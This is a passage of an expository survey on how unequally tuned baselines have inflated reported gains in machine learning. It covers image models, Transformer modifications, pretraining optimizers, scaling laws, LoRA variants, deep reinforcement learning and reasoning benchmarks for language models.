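Averaged over the six datasets, the tuned baseline scored 67.9%. Only Harmonic Networks did better, at 68.7%, and the next-best method scored 64.9%. Harmonic Networks beat the baseline on four of the six datasets, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. Three methods with lower averages than the baseline also beat it on satellite images.

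The retuning probably favoured the baseline a little. Brigato and colleagues used the baseline in preliminary experiments to decide how many trials to run and when to stop weak ones. Methods with extra settings had more to search but got no extra trials. One method also ran without its own loss functions, because the original description was too ambiguous to implement. These problems cast doubt on the exact ranking, but they could hardly explain the jump in the baseline's own scores.

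### Did the baselines borrow later recipes?

A defender of the original papers could reply that retuned baselines use training techniques nobody knew when those papers appeared. This is most plausible for ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier that became a standard baseline. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept its structure and changed only the training, which raised its accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4%.

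The new recipe blends pairs of training images, distorts images at random, uses a newer optimizer and makes 600 passes through the data instead of 90. Much of the recipe postdates 2015. Wightman and colleagues describe their search only as numerous variations and "a reasonable amount of grid search", so their tuning effort is hard to compare with that in the other studies.

Wightman and colleagues also retuned DeiT-S, a newer classifier about the same size as ResNet-50 but with a very different design. Its published accuracy was 79.8%, 3.7 points higher than the 76.1% for the ResNet-50 in a widely used software library. They developed a separate recipe for each network, both with 300 passes over the training data.

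| | ResNet-50 (%) | DeiT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe developed for ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| Recipe developed for DeiT-S | 79.2 | 80.4 |

When both networks use the same recipe, either can win, depending on the recipe. With each at its best, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points, down from 3.7. That lead is probably real, because ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across 100 random starts, and DeiT-S led by 1.3 points on a second set of test images.

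Other newer networks kept more of their lead. EfficientNet-B4's published accuracy was 82.9%, 6.8 points above the old ResNet-50 and 2.5 above the retrained one. It processes larger images, so the remaining gap isn't all due to its design. But nobody tuned it with the same care. Wightman and colleagues trained it only with recipes made for ResNet-50, which lowered its score.

Techniques already in use when DeiT-S appeared would have removed most of its lead over ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues list 78.4% accuracy for ResNet-50 trained with the DeiT paper's own recipe, which cuts the lead from 3.7 points to 1.4. Later work, which improved both networks, reduced the lead by only a further 0.9 points.

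The objection is even weaker against Brigato and colleagues, whose gains came mainly from tuning the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, all familiar long before 2017. Setting a triplet margin of 0.1 didn't require a later discovery either.

In domain generalisation, plain training beat the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that careful tuning, a bigger network and stronger distortion of the training images all contributed. They say their result "does not refute prior work", since rival methods might improve with the same techniques. But when they ran all eight rivals under the same conditions, none beat plain training by more than a point on average.

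One version of the objection has not been ruled out. A specialised algorithm may have had a real advantage when networks were smaller and researchers distorted their training images less, and newer techniques may now provide the same benefit without it. Testing this would require tuning the algorithm and the baseline equally, using only the older techniques. The result would matter for judging the original papers, but much less for choosing a method today.

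### Has the pattern held since 2024?

Retuning brought most methods close together, but not all of them. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 ways of adapting a large pretrained image model by training only a small number of parameters. After all 14 were tuned on 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each, 13 scored between 74.7% and 77.6%. One of these was BitFit, which adjusts only the constants the network adds at each step. Earlier papers had rated it as inferior, but with tuning it reached 75.6%. VPT-Shallow, another simple method, stayed far behind at 67.3%.

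The evidence from Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, is mixed. Semi-supervised methods learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, while the baseline uses only the labelled ones. Zhang and colleagues compared four such methods with the baseline on two pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, each fine-tuned in three ways. The baseline had the highest average score in four of the six combinations. On DINOv2 with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, the baseline scored 56.0% and the best semi-supervised method 50.2%. But on CLIP with LoRA, the semi-supervised method SoftMatch scored 59.7% and the baseline 55.7%.

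Zhang and colleagues' list of settings shows that they tuned the baseline more than the semi-supervised methods, though they call the comparison fair. With LoRA, they searched 24 combinations of settings for the baseline but only three learning rates for each semi-supervised method. They also trained the baseline for 50 passes and the others for 30. The settings they varied only for the baseline included the drop path rate, which controls how often training randomly skips part of the network. They left it at zero for all the semi-supervised methods. Mai and colleagues had found that this setting was particularly important and that leaving it at zero significantly hurt performance.

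Here the unequal tuning favoured the baseline. Under Dodge and colleagues' rule that a win on the smaller budget stands, SoftMatch's win on CLIP is good evidence that unlabelled images can still help. The baseline's four wins are harder to interpret because its extra tuning may explain them.

Some vision researchers now routinely tune their baselines. *SORA* (2026), on classifiers that can withstand maliciously altered images, reports that many baselines got at least as much tuning time as the new method. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026), on labelling the regions of an image, describes an automated search over the same three settings for every method. The baseline, a simple linear classifier, needed this search because switching between two fixed configurations could change its score by more than 30 points, while the new method's score changed only modestly.

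Rankings can also reverse without retuning the baseline. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a method for finding flaws, such as air bubbles and pen marks, in scanned tissue slides. In the original paper, the new method scored 0.784 and an existing tool scored 0.762. In the rerun, the existing tool scored 0.755, but the new method fell to 0.688. The rerun used 2,185 clean training images, whereas the original paper reported 63,000, and the details needed to recreate the larger set aren't public. This is weak evidence about tuning, but it shows that a new method's score can be as hard to trust as a baseline's.

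The broadest recent evidence comes from outside vision. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 5 to write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each baseline had to run within half an hour on ordinary processors, without pretrained models. The median baseline covered 95.5% of the distance between a trivial guess and the published deep-learning score. On 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published score, but on six of the other 24 it covered less than half the distance.

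For most tasks, Claude had access to the published score it had to beat. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues withheld the task descriptions and cut back the text of the original papers, and the median baseline still covered 82–83% of the distance. The time it takes to tune baselines by hand is a much weaker excuse now that a language model can write a competitive baseline in a single attempt.

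## What happened when language-model baselines were retuned?

In the mid-2010s, many language researchers worked on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small neural network learns for each word. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings seemed to beat older methods, which count how often words appear near each other. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, traced much of this lead to design choices and hyperparameters. When they applied the same choices to the counting methods, those methods improved by similar amounts, and no method was best overall.

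Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned whole language models. Such a model predicts the next word of a text, and researchers often score it by perplexity. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came next at position i in a text of n words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is the exponential of the model's loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words.

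The baseline was the LSTM, a 1997 design that processes text word by word and keeps a running memory. Melis and colleagues compared it with the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. They tuned all three by Bayesian optimisation, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The table shows perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

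| Design | Published earlier | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be noise, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is small but probably real. The highway network improved least. Melis and colleagues suspect that its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, but they can't rule out that their own set-up favoured the LSTM. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the highway network practically tied, though Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors had.

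They also measured how much worse a model performs when its settings were tuned on a different dataset. Earlier researchers had tuned models on the Penn Treebank and reused the settings on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A one-layer LSTM with these reused settings had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, compared with 65.9 for the same design tuned on Wikitext-2. This difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs after tuning.

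### Transformer modifications under one recipe

The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, soon replaced the LSTM, and researchers proposed many modifications to the new design. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and found that most didn't meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were small changes, made the model bigger or slower, or had been developed in that same codebase. A better activation function (the simple formula a network applies between its layers) cut perplexity from 6.3 to 6.0 without extra computation. To check for programming errors, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new version was correct.

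Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed, apart from switching the optimizer for a few variants, so this wasn't strictly a retuning study. The settings came from an existing standard Transformer, which could favour the baseline. The researchers argue that a truly useful modification should work without special settings, and that if the settings were the problem, at least a few modifications should have happened to suit them. The first argument makes sense for an engineer who wants an improvement that works straight away, but it doesn't show which design is better when both are well tuned. The second is weaker because the settings weren't chosen at random and were already known to work well on the standard design.

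Narang and colleagues tuned one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its original loss after a short training run was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two improved on the original. The best reached a loss of 2.27, which closed about 60% of the gap but still left the model worse than the baseline. Part of that improvement came from making the model slightly larger.

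*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 other modifications, mostly newer, in models with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline from three random starts to measure the noise. After correcting for the number of modifications tested, they found that two were clearly better than the baseline and five clearly worse. At 3 billion parameters, models with one of the two better modifications failed to train from all three random starts.

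Zhao and colleagues also chose not to tune each method separately, arguing that this would bring back the confound they wanted to remove. They acknowledge that the winner that failed to train might succeed with a different recipe. Their results at 3 billion parameters are more favourable to the modifications than the title suggests. All seven promising modifications that finished training at that size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But they trained the baseline only once at that size, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven look better than they are.

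### Faster optimizers and a weak AdamW

Training from scratch is the most expensive part of building a language model, so a faster optimizer could save a lot of money. The usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rest of the step. It updates each parameter w by the rule

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, and the fraction is Adam's usual step, with m and v as running averages of the gradient (the slope of the loss) and of its square. Papers on newer optimizers often claim to train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. As Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of the field, points out, these papers differ in tuning effort, model size and much else, so it is hard to tell a better optimizer from a badly tuned baseline.

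Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared the AdamW optimizer with ten others on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have shown up to a twofold speedup over this baseline without being any better than a tuned AdamW.

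Wen and colleagues define speedup by the amount of training text. They fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size N,

L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β

where D is the number of training tokens and α, B and β are constants for that size. Given the loss another optimizer reached, they solved for the D that AdamW would have needed and divided it by the D the other optimizer used. An optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that takes AdamW 13 billion has a speedup of 1.3.

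They started tuning each optimizer from settings close to those in the paper that introduced it. They varied one setting at a time over a grid, kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. For AdamW, they tuned eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and length of warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate climbs from near zero). They repeated the search for six combinations of model size and amount of data, ranging from about 20 to about 160 tokens per parameter.

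This took too much compute to repeat for every larger run, so they identified the settings that needed to change with scale. AdamW had four, and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, had only the learning rate. They retuned only those settings for six more combinations, then fitted a formula to predict good values for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size improved on the predicted settings by no more than 0.003.

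After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat each table of parameters as a whole instead of scaling every parameter separately. Their speedup was largest on the smallest models and fell to about 1.3 times on the middle sizes and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Soap's inventors, who were among the few to have tuned the baseline separately, had claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, which was closer to the measured result than most claims were.

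A real but much smaller advantage remained. A speedup of 1.1 saves about 9% of the training tokens. Some of that saving would disappear in practice, because each step with these optimizers takes up to 10% more computing even in a good implementation. The largest models averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks when trained with Muon and 67.2% when trained with AdamW. The company behind Kimi K2, a much larger model, nevertheless chose a variant of Muon. Wen and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, but that is well beyond the sizes they tested. They also checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so slightly worse predictions for the other optimizers could account for part of the decline.

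The original comparison for Sophia, another of the optimizers, was flawed even though Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate. They claimed a twofold speedup, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at a much lower learning rate than it otherwise would. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. This finding is more credible because three of the study's four authors had helped invent Sophia.

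### Settings that don't transfer and rankings that change midway

Many researchers gave a new optimizer and AdamW the same learning rate and weight decay. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. These values differ partly because each AdamW step shrinks a parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so an optimizer that works best at a lower learning rate needs a higher weight decay to get the same shrinkage. Lion usually needs a lower learning rate than AdamW because it uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, so every parameter moves by the full learning rate at each step.

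Small tuning errors can change how optimizers rank. On a model with 520 million parameters, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated most of its lead over Mars, an optimizer based on AdamW.

The result of a comparison also depends on when the models are measured. In a typical run, the learning rate rises during warm-up and later decays towards zero, and much of the final improvement comes during the decay. A model halfway through a 10-billion-token run still has a high learning rate, so it isn't equivalent to a model that has finished a 5-billion-token run. Some configurations also improve quickly at first and then level off. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times during the decay, so someone who compared them partway through could pick the worse one. They recommend comparing only models that have finished training.

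### A second benchmark with a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi independently ran a similar comparison in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU hours. The two groups agree that some alternatives, including Mars, beat a well-tuned AdamW, that weight decay is essential, and that the learning rate should fall to a very low value by the end of training. They also agree that the best optimizer depends on how long training lasts.

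But the studies disagree about which optimizers are best. On models with 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars and AdEMAMix, another relative of AdamW, performed much better than the rest. They also found that Soap beat AdamW in shorter runs but lost to it in longer ones, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Soap's advantage grew with more data.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of up to about 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Mars and AdEMAMix average out the noise in the gradients, which helps most when batches are small. On larger models, Wen and colleagues also searched more learning rates and settled on higher ones. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the dispute, and nobody has tested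 it by rerunning both benchmarks with the same batches. Familiarity with AdEMAMix could also have contributed, since Pagliardini had led its development.

Semenov and colleagues also show that software defaults can determine the result of a comparison. In their tests on a model with 583 million parameters, Soap beat AdamW under settings from a popular codebase that Soap's inventors had built on. These settings included a very low weight decay and a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. AdamW came out ahead when they raised the weight decay, let the learning rate fall further and removed an extra term from the loss.

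### The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

Poor settings can also distort conclusions about much more than which method is better. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. The computing used in training, C, is roughly 6 times the number of parameters N times the number of tokens D. They found that the best model size grows as

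N ∝ C^0.73

which leaves D to grow as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.50 for both. With 100 times as much computing, a developer following Kaplan would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. A developer following Hoffmann would increase both tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of computing.

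In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and corrected it step by step. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 with a calculated adjustment for batch size.

| Set-up, with each correction added to the last | Exponent |
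|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computing in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one Adam setting for each model size | 0.50 |

The last-layer correction changes how compute is counted, and the other two change training settings. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size. The smallest models should ideally have finished training before then, so they needed extra text just to get past the warm-up. Batches of about half a million tokens were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred steps on a small compute budget. Larger models had enough steps and were affected much less. Using the same settings for every size therefore made small models look worse than they were and exaggerated how quickly the best model size grows with the compute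 budget.

On these figures, the settings account for roughly 60% of the change in the exponent, though the share depends on the order of the corrections. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give tuning a smaller role. When they left out the parameters that convert words into numbers, as Kaplan had, and kept to Kaplan's small model sizes, a formula fitted to Chinchilla's data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.74 when they left out those parameters and 0.49 when they counted every parameter.

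The two explanations conflict less than they appear to, because Kaplan's adjustment had already removed much of the effect of batch size, leaving less for tuning to explain. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but went back to Kaplan's warm-up and way of counting, they got 0.72.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different setting, the learning-rate decay, which Kaplan had supposedly failed to match to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they later reached 0.50 with no decay at all. Pearce and Song also found little effect. Hoffmann's result held up, although the decay explained little of its disagreement with Kaplan's.

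Before anyone corrected the 2020 result, it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. According to Pearce and Song, developers used vast amounts of computing inefficiently on models that were too large for their training text. Both explanations rest on models much smaller than the ones developers planned using the two laws. Porian and colleagues also point out that loss isn't a direct measure of what a model can do, and that all three faults matter less as models grow.

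### Fine-tuning with equal searches

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further to adapt it to a particular task, and testers also use it to elicit a model's abilities. LoRA, the most popular method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction. For a table of parameters W, it uses W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables whose width is called the rank. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 8, B and A together have about 65,000, or 0.4% as many.

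Researchers have published dozens of LoRA variants, often claiming large gains. The DoRA paper, for example, reported a 37% improvement on commonsense questions. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA, searching a wide range of learning rates for every method. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 percentage points apart. When they tested four of the variants on larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the gaps in the main comparisons ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points.

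Comparing PiSSA, one of the variants, with plain LoRA shows how a fixed learning rate creates a false difference. The accuracies below are for both methods on mathematics problems, using a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Best rate for each | 20.5 | 20.7 |

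A researcher who tested both methods at a learning rate of 0.0002 would report a 3-point gain for PiSSA, and one who used 0.0011 would report a 4-point loss. When each method uses its best learning rate, the difference between them is smaller than the random variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply it bends as the parameters change. Suppose the loss for a single parameter x is ½kx², where k is the curvature. Its slope is kx, so one training step changes x to

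x − ηkx = (1 − ηk)x

The parameter shrinks towards the best value, zero, only if the learning rate η is below 2/k, where k is the curvature. Above that, every step overshoots by more than the last. Ten times the curvature therefore needs about a tenth of the learning rate. PiSSA starts its correction from the most important components of the original parameters. Lee and colleagues measured about ten times as much curvature there as at plain LoRA's starting point, and on one model PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower than LoRA's. The rule is only rough, because two other variants had up to 100 times the curvature but needed a rate only about 18 times lower.

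*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on language and image tasks. With suitable settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants, and the learning rate mattered more than any other setting.

Some variants may still have a small advantage. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, DoRA was about 1 point ahead of plain LoRA at low ranks, while PiSSA was behind at low ranks and slightly ahead at high ones. They also mention LoRA-One, which they didn't test. Its inventors searched learning rates thoroughly and still reported a gain of about 2%, which is much better evidence than a 37% gain at a single learning rate.

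## What happened when reinforcement-learning baselines were retuned?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more. In HalfCheetah, a common test task, the agent controls the joints of a simulated two-legged animal and earns reward for running. The agent produces its own training data by acting, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of examples. An agent that happens on a clumsy way of moving early in training gathers more experience of moving that way and may never find a better one. Two runs with identical settings can therefore produce very different results because they started from different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found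 that a simulated humanoid learned to walk backwards under some seeds and to hop on one leg under others.

With this much noise, it is easy to confuse luck with unequal tuning. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, and algorithm A has gained 10 points from tuning that B didn't get. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 12.6 points, so the false lead could be mistaken for luck. With 100 runs of each, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, and the same lead looks like solid evidence for A.

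### Seeds and codebases

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. The test seems to have used scores from throughout training, which aren't independent, so the p-value is probably too small. But papers at the time often averaged five runs or fewer, so a researcher could have published one group as a new method and the other as its baseline.

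This difference was pure noise, because both groups had the same settings. Noise becomes unequal tuning when researchers choose which seeds to report. According to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), several well-known codebases included code that searched for the best seed. Henderson and colleagues note that some papers reported only the best few of their runs. Doing this for a new method but not for the baseline gives the new method the advantage of the best of many trials. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends using more seeds, but this helps against noise only if researchers report every run.

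Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO with the same settings in three codebases that researchers used for baselines. The table shows average rewards over five runs on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

| Codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

The standard errors are all below 320, so noise can't explain the largest gaps. A new algorithm that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would score higher than TRPO from two of the codebases but lower than TRPO from the original one.

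Settings mattered just as much. PPO, a successor to TRPO, scored 2,790 on Hopper with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one. Henderson and colleagues suspect that the larger network needed a different learning rate or other adjustments. They advise researchers to tune a baseline until it at least matches its originally published score. Matching that score is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough if the original researchers barely tuned the method.

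### Why PPO beat TRPO

TRPO limits how much each training step can change the policy. PPO is meant to do the same with a simpler formula that stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once the change exceeds a set fraction. Researchers widely credited this "clipping" for PPO's better results.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine other details in the standard PPO code that the TRPO baselines lacked. For example, the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation and, on some tasks, lowers the learning rate during training. They tested both algorithms with and without these details, training at least 80 agents for each average in the table.

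| Task | TRPO without details | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison was of PPO with the details against TRPO without them, and it gives PPO a lead of 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Adding the details to TRPO cuts that lead by about half on Walker2d and by 90% on Hopper. On Humanoid, it puts TRPO ahead by 224 points.

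Each average covers 80 agents, so noise is a minor concern, but the tuning was still unequal. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and added one of their own, whereas PPO used the standard combination. TRPO's win on Humanoid may therefore be partly due to its wider search. The extra search matters less for the main finding, because PPO also improved on all three tasks when it used the details, without any search over combinations.

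They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the implementation details that worked best without it. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly more than standard PPO, but 2,867 on Walker2d, well below standard PPO's 3,292. Clipping may therefore help on some tasks, though much less than people had thought.

### Random search as a baseline

Mania and colleagues asked how well a much simpler method could do. Their policy has no neural network. It multiplies the agent's sensor readings by a table of numbers M to get the joint movements. At each step, the method picks several random directions δ in which to change M, and tries the policy with a small change in each direction and in its opposite. If r₊ and r₋ are the two rewards, the update is

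M ← M + (α / bσ) Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

where the sum covers the b most promising directions, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and α sets the size of the step. M moves towards changes that earned more than their opposites.

Random search matched or beat well-known methods on several tasks, but not all. After a million simulated time steps, it scored 3,047 on Hopper, compared with about 2,300 for PPO. On Walker2d, it scored 894, compared with about 3,500 for PPO. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, it scored 5,024, while a more complex method called SAC reached about 11,500.

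Mania and colleagues did not retune the rival methods but took their scores from published papers, partly by reading them off charts. They tuned their simple method, random search, on three seeds and reported its best settings on the same three seeds, so its scores include some luck. During training, they also removed a bonus for staying upright, because it made random search learn to stand still. All of these choices favoured random search.

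They then ran the chosen settings on 100 new seeds, which was feasible because random search needed at most a fifteenth of the computing of the fastest competing method. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the six tasks and 20% of the time on Walker2d. The larger number of seeds makes the random search results more trustworthy, but there are no comparable results for the other methods, which researchers had tested on three to six seeds.

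### Noise and scoring rules on Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured the noise in results on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets two to three hours of play per game. Most published results came from three or five runs. The researchers ran five algorithms 100 times each and found that the usual summary score, the median across games, took 50 to 100 runs to estimate reliably. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement about 100. One published comparison ranked the algorithm OTR above another, DER, but DER may have been better.

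Few groups can do that many runs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores), which is less noisy.

Another of the rankings was misleading because of a difference in scoring, which more runs would not have corrected. An algorithm called CURL had a higher published score than DER, and CURL's result was based on 20 runs, more than any of the other four. But CURL's inventors used a scoring rule that involved taking a maximum, whereas researchers usually average the scores from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL's published result. Their 100 runs strongly suggest that DER is the better algorithm.

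### Reasoning gains in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes out a solution to a problem, for example in mathematics, and a program checks the final answer. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like that in the correct solutions. Many papers report the results on very small benchmarks. AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

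In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first measured how much a finished model's score depends on test conditions. They used nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Largest reported variation in a model's score (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word | 15 |
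| Top-p, which excludes unlikely words | 8 |
| Computer hardware | 8 |

Scores also fell when questions lacked the model's expected format or when the output limit cut answers short.

Only the seed is pure noise. Testers can tune the temperature, top-p, prompt and output limit, and their values varied widely across papers, with temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Hardware can't favour either model if both run on the same machine, but it can create a false difference if a researcher tests only the new model and copies the old one's score from a paper.

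Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models using the same hardware, software and scoring for all of them, but the best sampling settings and appropriate prompt format for each. They ran the three smallest benchmarks ten times and the other three benchmarks three times. The table shows gains over the shared starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025.

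| Model after reinforcement learning | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 |

The Open-RS paper claimed gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but almost none of those gains remained. According to Hochlehnert, the paper averaged 32 answers per question, so luck in sampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Differences in settings, software or hardware are more plausible.

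DeepScaleR's gain held up on both tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues were perhaps too harsh on some of the other models, because they compared the new models' average scores on AIME 2024 with the range of the starting model's individual runs. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. From the spread they report, STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, though they found no significant improvement. A stronger reason to doubt STILL-3 is that most of its gain disappeared on AIME 2025, which may mean that its training suited the older test. The repeated runs vary only the models' answers. Nobody retrained the models, so luck in training could still account for some of the differences.

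Models that started with less training gained more. On the MATH-500 benchmark, three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, while the version Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. On AIME 2024, though, two of the three methods reached 28.0% and 30.7%, while the developers' version scored 15.7%.

### Starting models that scored too low

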